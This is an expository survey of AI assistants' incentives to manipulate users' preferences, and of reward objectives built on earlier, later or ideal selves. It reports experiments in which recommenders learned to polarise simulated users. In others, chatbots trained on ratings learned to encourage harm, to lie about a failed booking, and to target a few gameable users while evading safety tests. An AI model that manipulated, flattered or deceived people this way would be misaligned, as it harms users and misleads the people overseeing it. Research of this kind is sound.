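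The evidence about φ comes from a person who has some particular θ at the time. Suppose the assistant plans to ask Bob, who may become a conspiracy theorist, how to score all three steps of his example, and will treat his answer as φ. If it asks him before converting him, the best plan is to leave him alone, which scores 30. If it converts him first, his answer makes three steps of conspiracy theories worth 300. The assistant can therefore choose which answer it gets by deciding whether to convert him before asking.

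If both versions of the person would give the same answer, the assistant would gain nothing by choosing which one to bring about. Both might agree, for example, that it should not lie to them. A stable φ could be based on whatever every version the assistant could bring about would accept, but this may be too little to guide most decisions. Making φ hard to change is also not enough, because an assistant with a long enough horizon may still gain by changing it.

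A designer could instead fix the rule for inferring φ in advance. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so people must settle a great deal beforehand to make it uninfluenceable. Bob would have to decide how to judge changes in his preferences before he had the experiences that might give him good reasons to judge them differently.

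## Influence learned by recommenders and language models

An assistant that would gain by changing someone's preferences may never do so, either because it doesn't learn how during training or because the person's preferences don't change. Researchers have mostly studied these two possibilities separately. When they train a system on feedback to see what it learns, they usually simulate the people, whose reactions follow rules or prompts the researchers wrote. When they measure changes in real people, they usually choose the system's behavior themselves, so the system has not learned to influence anyone.

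*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve a system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. The theory of influence incentives shows only when they are present, not when they are revealed or pursued.

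### Early simulations of recommenders

Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the reward stays the same. In one of their tests, which involves no people, an agent chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. Defecting has neither effect. The agent learns only from its immediate reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

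The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still ignored the future, but the selection step favored learners that had cooperated earlier and were now collecting the benefit. Even without a population, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with the extra point. A designer who sets the horizon to one step therefore can't be sure the system will be myopic.

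Krueger and colleagues' second environment is a simulated news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Users become more interested in whatever topic it puts at the top, and those who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation is designed so that interests shift under any recommender, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is the extra shift under population-based training. This extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

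They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to change its users, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. Context swapping worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that plans ahead. The recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The user's θ consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source; for a "strong left" user, they start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research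 that found such a backlash among social media users.

Left-wing posts alone would earn an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong left user. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75. Showing those eight first, followed by 22 left-wing posts, would earn an average of 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to provoke the user.

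The recommender, trained by Q-learning on five kinds of user, learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter mainly showing posts from the other side, and the rest mainly showing posts the user now liked more than before. It did the same with partisan users it had not been trained on. With centrists, whose preferences it could not change, it recommended what they already liked.

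The recommender didn't need the manipulative strategy to score well. A simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the posts and then repeated the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. But the learning algorithm kept converging on the manipulative strategy when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They describe their model of polarization as greatly simplified. The result is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can find and use an opportunity to change preferences, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders have one.

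### Language models trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment with a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

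- **Therapy talk.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and gives a good rating to a reply that supports this. The chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
- **Booking assistance.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
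- **Action advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The user's question reveals an opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

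The experiments measured the chatbot's behavior and, in the action-advice setting, the simulated user's actions, but not whether anyone's preferences changed. In therapy talk and political questions, the user already has the desire or opinion, and the chatbot learns to go along with it. A false booking confirmation changes what the user believes, much as hiding the wire for staples changed what the assistant could observe. Action advice is closest to Bob's case because the chatbot affects an early choice and is rewarded for it later, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

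Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, meaning users whose approval could be won with harmful replies. Even when this share was 2%, the chatbot learned to identify these users from their background information and to encourage harm only with them. It did so whether or not it was told that these users were gullible.

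Even a small minority of gameable users can be enough to reward a model for treating them differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, and the rest approve only of sound advice. Always giving sound advice satisfies 98% of users, while adapting to each group satisfies 100%. The possible gain is small, but the ratings don't penalize pursuing it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training data, which had little effect on the harmful behavior even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Second, they had another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this veto, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In booking assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to steer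 users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also missed much of the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original, and the scores of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users did not differ from the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the behavior. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

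These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten, but training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict the theory that longer horizons make more influence worthwhile. They did not use real users, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. This is evidence that models can learn to influence real people's beliefs, though in a lower-stakes setting.

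### Does human approval make chatbots sycophantic?

Widely used chatbots are sycophantic. A common explanation is that developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer agreement. If so, sycophancy is real-world evidence that systems learn to please whoever rates them. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that the early evidence conflicts. One study found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on preferences, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result.

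In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by running three sycophancy tests on each of three model families whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example replies, and then do preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

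The largest increase in sycophancy from any stage after fine-tuning came from rewarding answers whose correctness a program could check. OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this further stage. A rise in sycophancy therefore need not result from rewarding it.

Human ratings slightly favor agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analyzed three collections of human judgments. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the others were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Some of this preference is reasonable, because people are often right and a good reply should then agree with them.

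The collections differ in the more troubling cases, where the user is wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to study differences in values. The incentive to flatter seems to depend on who rates the replies and what the researchers ask them to judge.

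AI judges can also create an incentive to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. They then trained a small model against scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing them had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and decreased it in others. Placing a simulated user's profile directly before that user's question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

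Both papers measured how models behave, not how users are affected. They are evidence against the claim that human approval is the main source of sycophancy in current chatbots, but weaker evidence against the danger that Williams and colleagues describe. The preference training that Yang and colleagues examined used fixed comparisons, which don't show how a model's replies affect a person's later ratings. A model trained this way therefore can't learn that changing someone leads to higher ratings.

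### What sycophantic chatbots do to real users

A chatbot's sycophantic agreement can affect people, whatever causes it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. Some talked to a chatbot designed to affirm their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others talked to one that was not sycophantic.

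Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict, at 2.07 and 1.55 points for being in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference.

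These are changes in beliefs and stated intentions after one interaction, and they need not be changes in preferences. Someone who comes to believe they did nothing wrong may be less willing to apologize without changing their mind about when people ought to apologize. This change would still count as a change in θ if θ is defined broadly as a person's whole cognitive state.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported that people rated its replies 9% higher in quality, both in the live chats and in an experiment with imagined conflicts. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward a behavior that also makes people more certain of themselves.

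Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

The outcome closest to a preference was whom people would turn to for personal advice. They generally favored close friends and family over the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the sycophantic chatbot than for users of the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The difference appeared early and persisted through the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. They felt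 increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

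### Wanting an assistant more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal topics or politics.

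The study separates liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, their desire to continue or repeat it. On scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions differed from the relationship-avoiding ones as follows:

| Measure | What it captures | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | Liking | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | Liking | +5.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Wanting | +6.0 |
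| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Wanting | +5.8 |
| Positive mood after a conversation | Mood | +2.5 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | Belief | +4.9 |

The averages hide opposite trends in engagement and sadness. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew for every version, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. After four weeks, relationship-seeking behavior had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

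Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less over the month. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed this pattern. If people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

In one measure of behavior, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. Relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones, though a moderately relationship-seeking version received the most. Moderate relationship-seeking also had the strongest effect on engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28 on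 a scale where the default version was at 0, the most effective at 0.5 and the most relationship-seeking at 1.

Liking and wanting would give an assistant different incentives. If it is rewarded for how engaging people find each conversation, it gains less from seeking a relationship as people get used to that behavior. Ratings from a first conversation therefore overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later, and Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings from single interactions. But if the assistant is rewarded for return visits, it could gain by making people want it more even as they enjoy it less. The study doesn't show whether people would have chosen to return more often, because the sessions followed a fixed schedule.

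These studies also compare chatbots with each other, whereas the earlier definition of influence compares a chatbot with inaction. People gradually warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions, so those versions may have changed them too. Kirk and colleagues had a second group of 1,506 people use a chatbot only once, which is closer to an inaction baseline. People who used one for the full month had a stronger desire for future companionship than this group, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise measured differences in advice-seeking and social satisfaction relative to a neutral chatbot. Random assignment to chatbot versions within each study does rule out ordinary drift and noise, such as people's changing answers about who should get a kidney, because these would affect every version equally.

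### From training reward to lasting preferences

None of these studies shows that a deployed assistant changes people's lasting preferences because doing so raised its training reward. Researchers designed the chatbots that affected real users, and the systems that learned to change preferences did so with simulated users.

Evidence that a commercial chatbot changes its users would not by itself close this gap. A sycophantic reply earns a better rating immediately, so training could favor it even if no user's preferences changed. Any change in users would then be a side effect, though it could still fall under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of an influence incentive. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a shorter horizon would help no more in this case than it did with clickbait.

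Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest how to tell the difference. They say a system exploits its influence on users if it behaves differently from one trained the same way in a world where the system's actions don't affect users' later preferences. Such a world is easy to simulate, but developers can't create it with real people. They could approximate it by training one assistant on ratings from people who return many times and another only on ratings from people who have never used it. Only the first could be rewarded for changes it had caused. If the two had otherwise similar training data and the first changed new users more in tests, that would be evidence that the reward for influence was responsible.

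To show that the change lasts, researchers would have to measure people again well after they had stopped using the assistant. Kirk and colleagues measured the desire for future companionship at the end of the four weeks. Among people who had used a chatbot only once, they found no effect of its style on this desire a month later. It is unknown whether the effect of a month's use would fade.

It also matters which preferences change. In Kanwal and Tran's categories, a wish for an AI companion could be a short-term want, a practical goal or part of someone's identity. They cite evidence that values are relatively persistent, but these longer studies do not include values among their main outcomes. An assistant might change what someone wants this evening without affecting what they think matters in life, or it might affect both through years of small changes that a four-week experiment is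 too short to detect.

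## Whose preferences count: the earlier, present, later or ideal self

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to introduce the choice a designer faces when θ can change. The assistant could serve the Alice who gave the instruction, the Alice who wants fast food now, the Alice who will look back on the decision, or a wiser Alice who may never exist.

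It matters whether Alice's values have changed at all. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values but that fear stops him from acting on them, much as someone can reach for a chocolate while caring more about their health. Brenda, another atheist, finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Soon afterwards, dying after a car accident, she also asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed.

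If Alice is tempted, like Bill, refusing her the fast food serves the preferences she has now. If she has changed her mind, like Brenda, her earlier and present preferences conflict, and the assistant needs a rule for choosing between them. Her request sounds the same either way, so an assistant that can't tell the two cases apart will apply the rule in both.

### Serving the earlier self

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the θ the person had at the start:

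R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (over all H steps)

An assistant with this objective refuses to order the fast food. A developer might arrive at the objective by learning a user's reward function once and then training a chatbot to maximize it over long simulated conversations. The objective seems safe because it ignores any later θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making the person easier to please.

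An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Pettigrew retells, supports siding with the earlier self. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants who farm them. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he lets only his wife, Anna, cancel the document, and she promises not to cancel it even if he asks her to. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the other from it, but in an ethically important sense the older Pyotr is not the person Anna made her promise to.

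The same view of persons can also weaken the earlier self's claim. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves vary in strength, and that past commitments bind a later self less when these connections are weak. If Alice has changed a great deal, she may have less authority to cancel her old instruction, but the instruction also binds her less. Pyotr's case is stronger than Alice's because other people stand to lose their land.

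The main danger of optimizing the initial reward is reward lock-in, in which the assistant holds a person to an earlier θ that they would otherwise have left behind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrives, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to θ_natural, it would convert him again, against his current wishes. If someone endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when they start using a therapy chatbot, the chatbot may encourage those patterns even if the person was about to question them.

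Lock-in can also happen in the Overcooked kitchen. Suppose the person, who at first likes delivering only plates, wanders near a spare supply of onions and could easily carry one to a pot, which would help the team's score. Delivering it would make them want to spend more time on onions and less on plates. That change would be a loss under the original θ, so the robot has a reason to block them from delivering even one onion.

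Periodically relearning the reward function may not help, because the assistant has already shaped the person who answers. Bob would return to θ_natural if the assistant left him alone for one step before asking. Real preferences may not recover so quickly, and a developer would have to decide how long the assistant should wait.

### The writer's curse

Initial reward can also lead the assistant to change the person, even though the score ignores the new θ. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit, who wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems.

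Many philosophers think that past desires should carry no weight in present decisions. Richard Brandt, whom Pettigrew quotes, finds it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who for years gave up time with friends to practice music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. She has suddenly lost interest in music and wants to study physics, and her place at university depends on that earlier work. Pettigrew argues that she may reasonably give some weight to the wishes of her past selves who made those sacrifices, just as she might honor the wishes of a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her. This argument supports giving past desires some weight, whereas optimizing the initial reward gives them all the weight.

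In the version by Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and value each step of it at −10. To complete the example, suppose that the ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at 10 and that both versions of him value a step without poetry at 0. Encouragement takes one step to make him a poet. One step after the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and longs for it again.

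Over ten steps, constant encouragement gives Derek nine steps as a poet. By his original θ, these are worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 0, so an assistant with the initial-reward objective encourages him throughout. By the θ he has while living that life, the same nine steps are worth −90. The assistant changes Derek's preferences because the life that the ambitious Derek wants changes them. The objective scores that life only by his original θ, so the score would be the same however unhappy he was as a poet.

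Suppose the assistant instead plans at each moment using Derek's current θ, as though it will last. This is close to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which a person should act on their current aims. The assistant encourages Derek while he is ambitious, stops when he is unhappy, and starts again when his ambition returns. He is then an unhappy poet on every second step, for a total of −50. An assistant that maximized real-time reward, which counts how Derek will feel at each later step, would leave him alone.

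### Letting the last self judge

The final-reward objective scores every step by the θ the person has after the last one:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (over all H steps)

The argument for final reward is that people often understand what they want better in hindsight. But it gives the assistant more freedom to influence people than any objective discussed so far, because an objection counts only if the person still holds it at the end. Under real-time reward, the assistant gained by converting Bob only if there were at least three steps. Under final reward, one step is enough, because converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

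In the office game, final reward also gives the assistant no reason to persuade the worker early. Suppose there are ten rounds and the worker starts with θ = 0.5. The assistant can make 90 paperclips in each of the first nine rounds, although the worker would rather have the mixed batch, and use the tenth to persuade them to care only about paperclips. Its score is 9 × 90 = 810, the same as if it had persuaded the worker in the first round, because the worker's dissatisfaction during the first nine rounds doesn't lower the score.

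Final reward does better than initial reward in the clickbait example. Initial reward favors clickbait at every step, because it goes on counting each piece at the trusting user's value of 8, for a score of 80 over ten steps. Under final reward, the user's later regret counts against every piece of clickbait, so the recommender shows only news. In these examples, the two objectives lead to the following behavior:

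| Person at the start | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with θ_natural | Leaves him alone | Converts him |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | Keeps him one | Keeps him one |
| Ambitious Derek | Encourages him throughout | Encourages him until the last step |
| Trusting news reader | Shows clickbait throughout | Shows news throughout |
| Tired Diana | Leaves her alone | Nudges her |

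In Derek's case, the assistant stops encouraging him just before the end so that he becomes ambitious again. He then looks back on nine miserable steps as a poet and rates them at 90.

In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, an assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

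Researchers have discussed the same difficulty with nudges, the small changes that governments and firms make to steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a worry that L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised about this test. Some nudges lead to what Paul calls a personally transformative experience, one that changes a person's values. People may then approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

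Later approval can be sincere and still be a poor reason for a choice. In an example from Pettigrew's book, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She would love whichever child she had and be glad to have had that one instead of the other, so she can't use her future gladness to decide. Under final reward, the choice would depend on how strongly each future Deborah felt, so a stronger love for the child likely to develop cancer would count as a reason not to wait.

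### Do human ratings reward the last self?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard method of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because raters read complete replies before saying which is better. A reply that wins a rater over while they read it is therefore rewarded, whether it does so by good arguments, flattery or leaving something out.

The resemblance is close if users give one rating at the end of a long conversation and the developer trains the model to maximize it. For ratings of single replies, the resemblance requires assuming that each token, or fragment of text, is a step that may change the rater's preferences, and that raters return to the same state of mind before each new reply. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the same training looks myopic if a whole reply counts as one step. When the model can't infer its raters' states of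 mind, it learns a mixture of different people's judgments that may match no single θ.

The rater is also often someone other than the user. A model trained on contractors' ratings has an incentive to persuade contractors, and it influences users only to the extent that the same methods work on them. Carroll and colleagues point to sycophancy as a sign of this incentive, but Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training. The comparison with final reward is more useful as a warning about ratings collected after long conversations than as a description of how developers have trained models so far.

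### The ideal self

A designer who distrusts both the earlier and the later self can choose a reward parameter θ* and score every step by it:

R_θ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (over all H steps)

Carroll and colleagues call this objective "privileged reward" and see nothing wrong with it if θ* is the right standard. θ* could belong to one of the person's actual selves, such as the Alice who wants to be healthy, or to a self that never exists.

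Ideal-observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, takes the second approach, evaluating things by how an ideal observer would judge them. Brandt described this observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Firth required more, including knowledge of everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky wrote about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person.

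Both proposals offer a reason to overrule a person without simply imposing someone else's taste. If Alice wants fast food because she wrongly believes her illness is gone, a better-informed Alice would presumably still want to avoid it, and the assistant would be right to tell her so. But if she knows the risks and has decided she would rather enjoy her food, more information won't settle which of her preferences should count.

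Nobody can put Alice in an ideal state of mind and ask her what she wants, so an assistant would have to predict her answer and could not check the prediction against what an ideal Alice says. Some researchers try to infer a person's real preferences by correcting for known biases, for instance by treating eating a donut as a lapse if the person had said earlier that they didn't want one. This works only if eating the donut was in fact a lapse. The researchers have to make the same judgment that Pettigrew makes about Bill and Brenda, and build it into the model before seeing the evidence.

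The ideal self may also depend on which self is idealized. The Alice who gave the instruction wishes she were more disciplined, while the Alice who wants fast food may wish she worried less. If each became more like the person she wishes she were, their preferences could differ more. Unless both would reach the same view after enough reflection, someone has to choose which Alice to idealize.

Even a well-chosen θ* can lead to unwanted influence. If a designer decides that Derek's ambition represents his true self, the assistant will make him a poet and keep him unhappy, as it would under initial reward. To avoid this, θ* has to include some weight on how Derek will feel about the life he leads.

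### Giving weight to every self

Instead of choosing one self, an assistant could take all of them into account. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent person as someone who coordinates and satisfies their past, present and future desires as well as possible. But standard decision theory doesn't explain how to combine them. As *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out, it values an act A by

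V(A) = Σ_S p(S) · U(A, S)

where p(S) is the probability that the world is in state S, and U(A, S) is how much the person values doing A in that state. There is only one U, so the formula gives no guidance when the act itself will change it. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) takes this to be a serious problem for choices such as whether to have a child, and Carroll and colleagues read Paul as arguing that such choices have no rational basis.

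Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a case in which you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry, and to be married if you stay single. Bykvist argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about a life you never led. You should therefore compare how you would feel about marriage when married with how you would feel about single life when single.

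This rule helps Derek, who would feel worse about being a poet than he does about his present life. But under it, the assistant should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would feel better about that life. Carroll and colleagues object that the rule relies on trusting future selves, which is questionable when an assistant may have manipulated them.

Pettigrew rejects the idea that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about the book, Pettigrew suggests that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. When the result of each act is certain, the rule is:

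value of act a = α₁ · U₁(a) + α₂ · U₂(a) + … + αₙ · Uₙ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is how much self i values the world that a would bring about, and αᵢ is the weight given to that self. The weights add up to one. If the result is uncertain, the rule averages over the possible results, weighted by probability.

Pettigrew applies this to Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it allows so little independence. But she has read research suggesting that police training makes people value conformity more, so she expects to come to like the job. With one past, one present and one future self, Pettigrew's numbers give:

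| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self | Value with equal weights | Value if the future self gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | **7.3** | 3.6 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

If w is the weight on her future self, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 when w is above 25%. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines the weights, but he offers considerations a person might use to set them, such as gratitude for an earlier self's sacrifices, or how many memories, beliefs and values two selves share.

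### Does weighting remove the incentive?

With equal weights, Pettigrew's rule favors becoming easier to satisfy, a problem Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose an activist can either make their society less oppressive or learn to approve of it as it is. Their past, present and future selves would all value the first option at 6. The past and present selves value the second at 2, and the future self values it at 18. These are the same numbers as Aneri's, so under the rule the activist should learn to approve, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

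One reply is to give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. This may deal with the activist, but it doesn't help with an assistant that could make Aneri love police work, which is permissible. Giving future selves a small fixed weight doesn't remove the incentive to change people's preferences either. If Aneri's future self gets 10% of the weight, police work scores highest once that self values it above 42, so an assistant that could make her that enthusiastic would still gain by doing so.

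The number of future selves matters too. If police work would suit Aneri's later selves only slightly better than conservation, at 7 instead of 6, equal weights favor police work once she has nine or more later selves. She would have that many if each year of a long career counted as a self. A long horizon therefore favors influence here for the same reason as under real-time reward.

Pettigrew's better reply is to give a self less weight the more its values differ from the present self's. In another example, Fernando wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity but knows he will want the money for his children when he retires. The more strongly his future self would object, the further its values are from his present ones and the less weight it gets. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando will still make the commitment, however extreme his future self's values become.

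Whether this works depends on how fast the weight falls. Let d be the difference between how much Aneri's future and present selves value police work, which is 16 in the table. Police work is worth 2 + w · d, so it wins if w · d is above 4. If the weight is 1/(1 + d), then w · d is always below 1, and she won't join however much her future self would value police work. If the weight is 1/(1 + √d), she would join if her future self valued it at 27. A designer who wanted to rule out the incentive would have to make the weight fall at least roughly as fast as 1/d, and Pettigrew's general case for favoring similar selves doesn't require that.

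Even the faster rule fails if the change is gradual. Suppose an assistant can move Aneri toward police work in 16 stages. By her values at the time, each stage makes her life worth 0.25 less, but once she has adjusted, she values it 0.75 more than she did before. The self after each stage is at a distance of 1 from the self before it, so its weight is 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. Each stage then has a net value of 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.75 = +0.25, and the rule accepts it. After 16 stages she values her life at 18 instead of 6, and she has the same enthusiasm for police work that the rule would have rejected as a single change.

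The assistant could prevent this by always measuring distance from Aneri's original self. But her original values would then keep most of the weight for the rest of her life, which brings back much of the lock-in that made initial reward unattractive. This approach would also count against good changes, such as recovery from severe depression.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but raise two further difficulties. If the weights change at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. For example, if Fernando could cancel his commitment at retirement, the self who had the most weight then would cancel it. Pettigrew replies that such reversals, and the losses that others can inflict by exploiting them, don't make a person irrational. But they are a practical problem for an assistant, because someone who knew when its weights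 would shift could time requests to take advantage.

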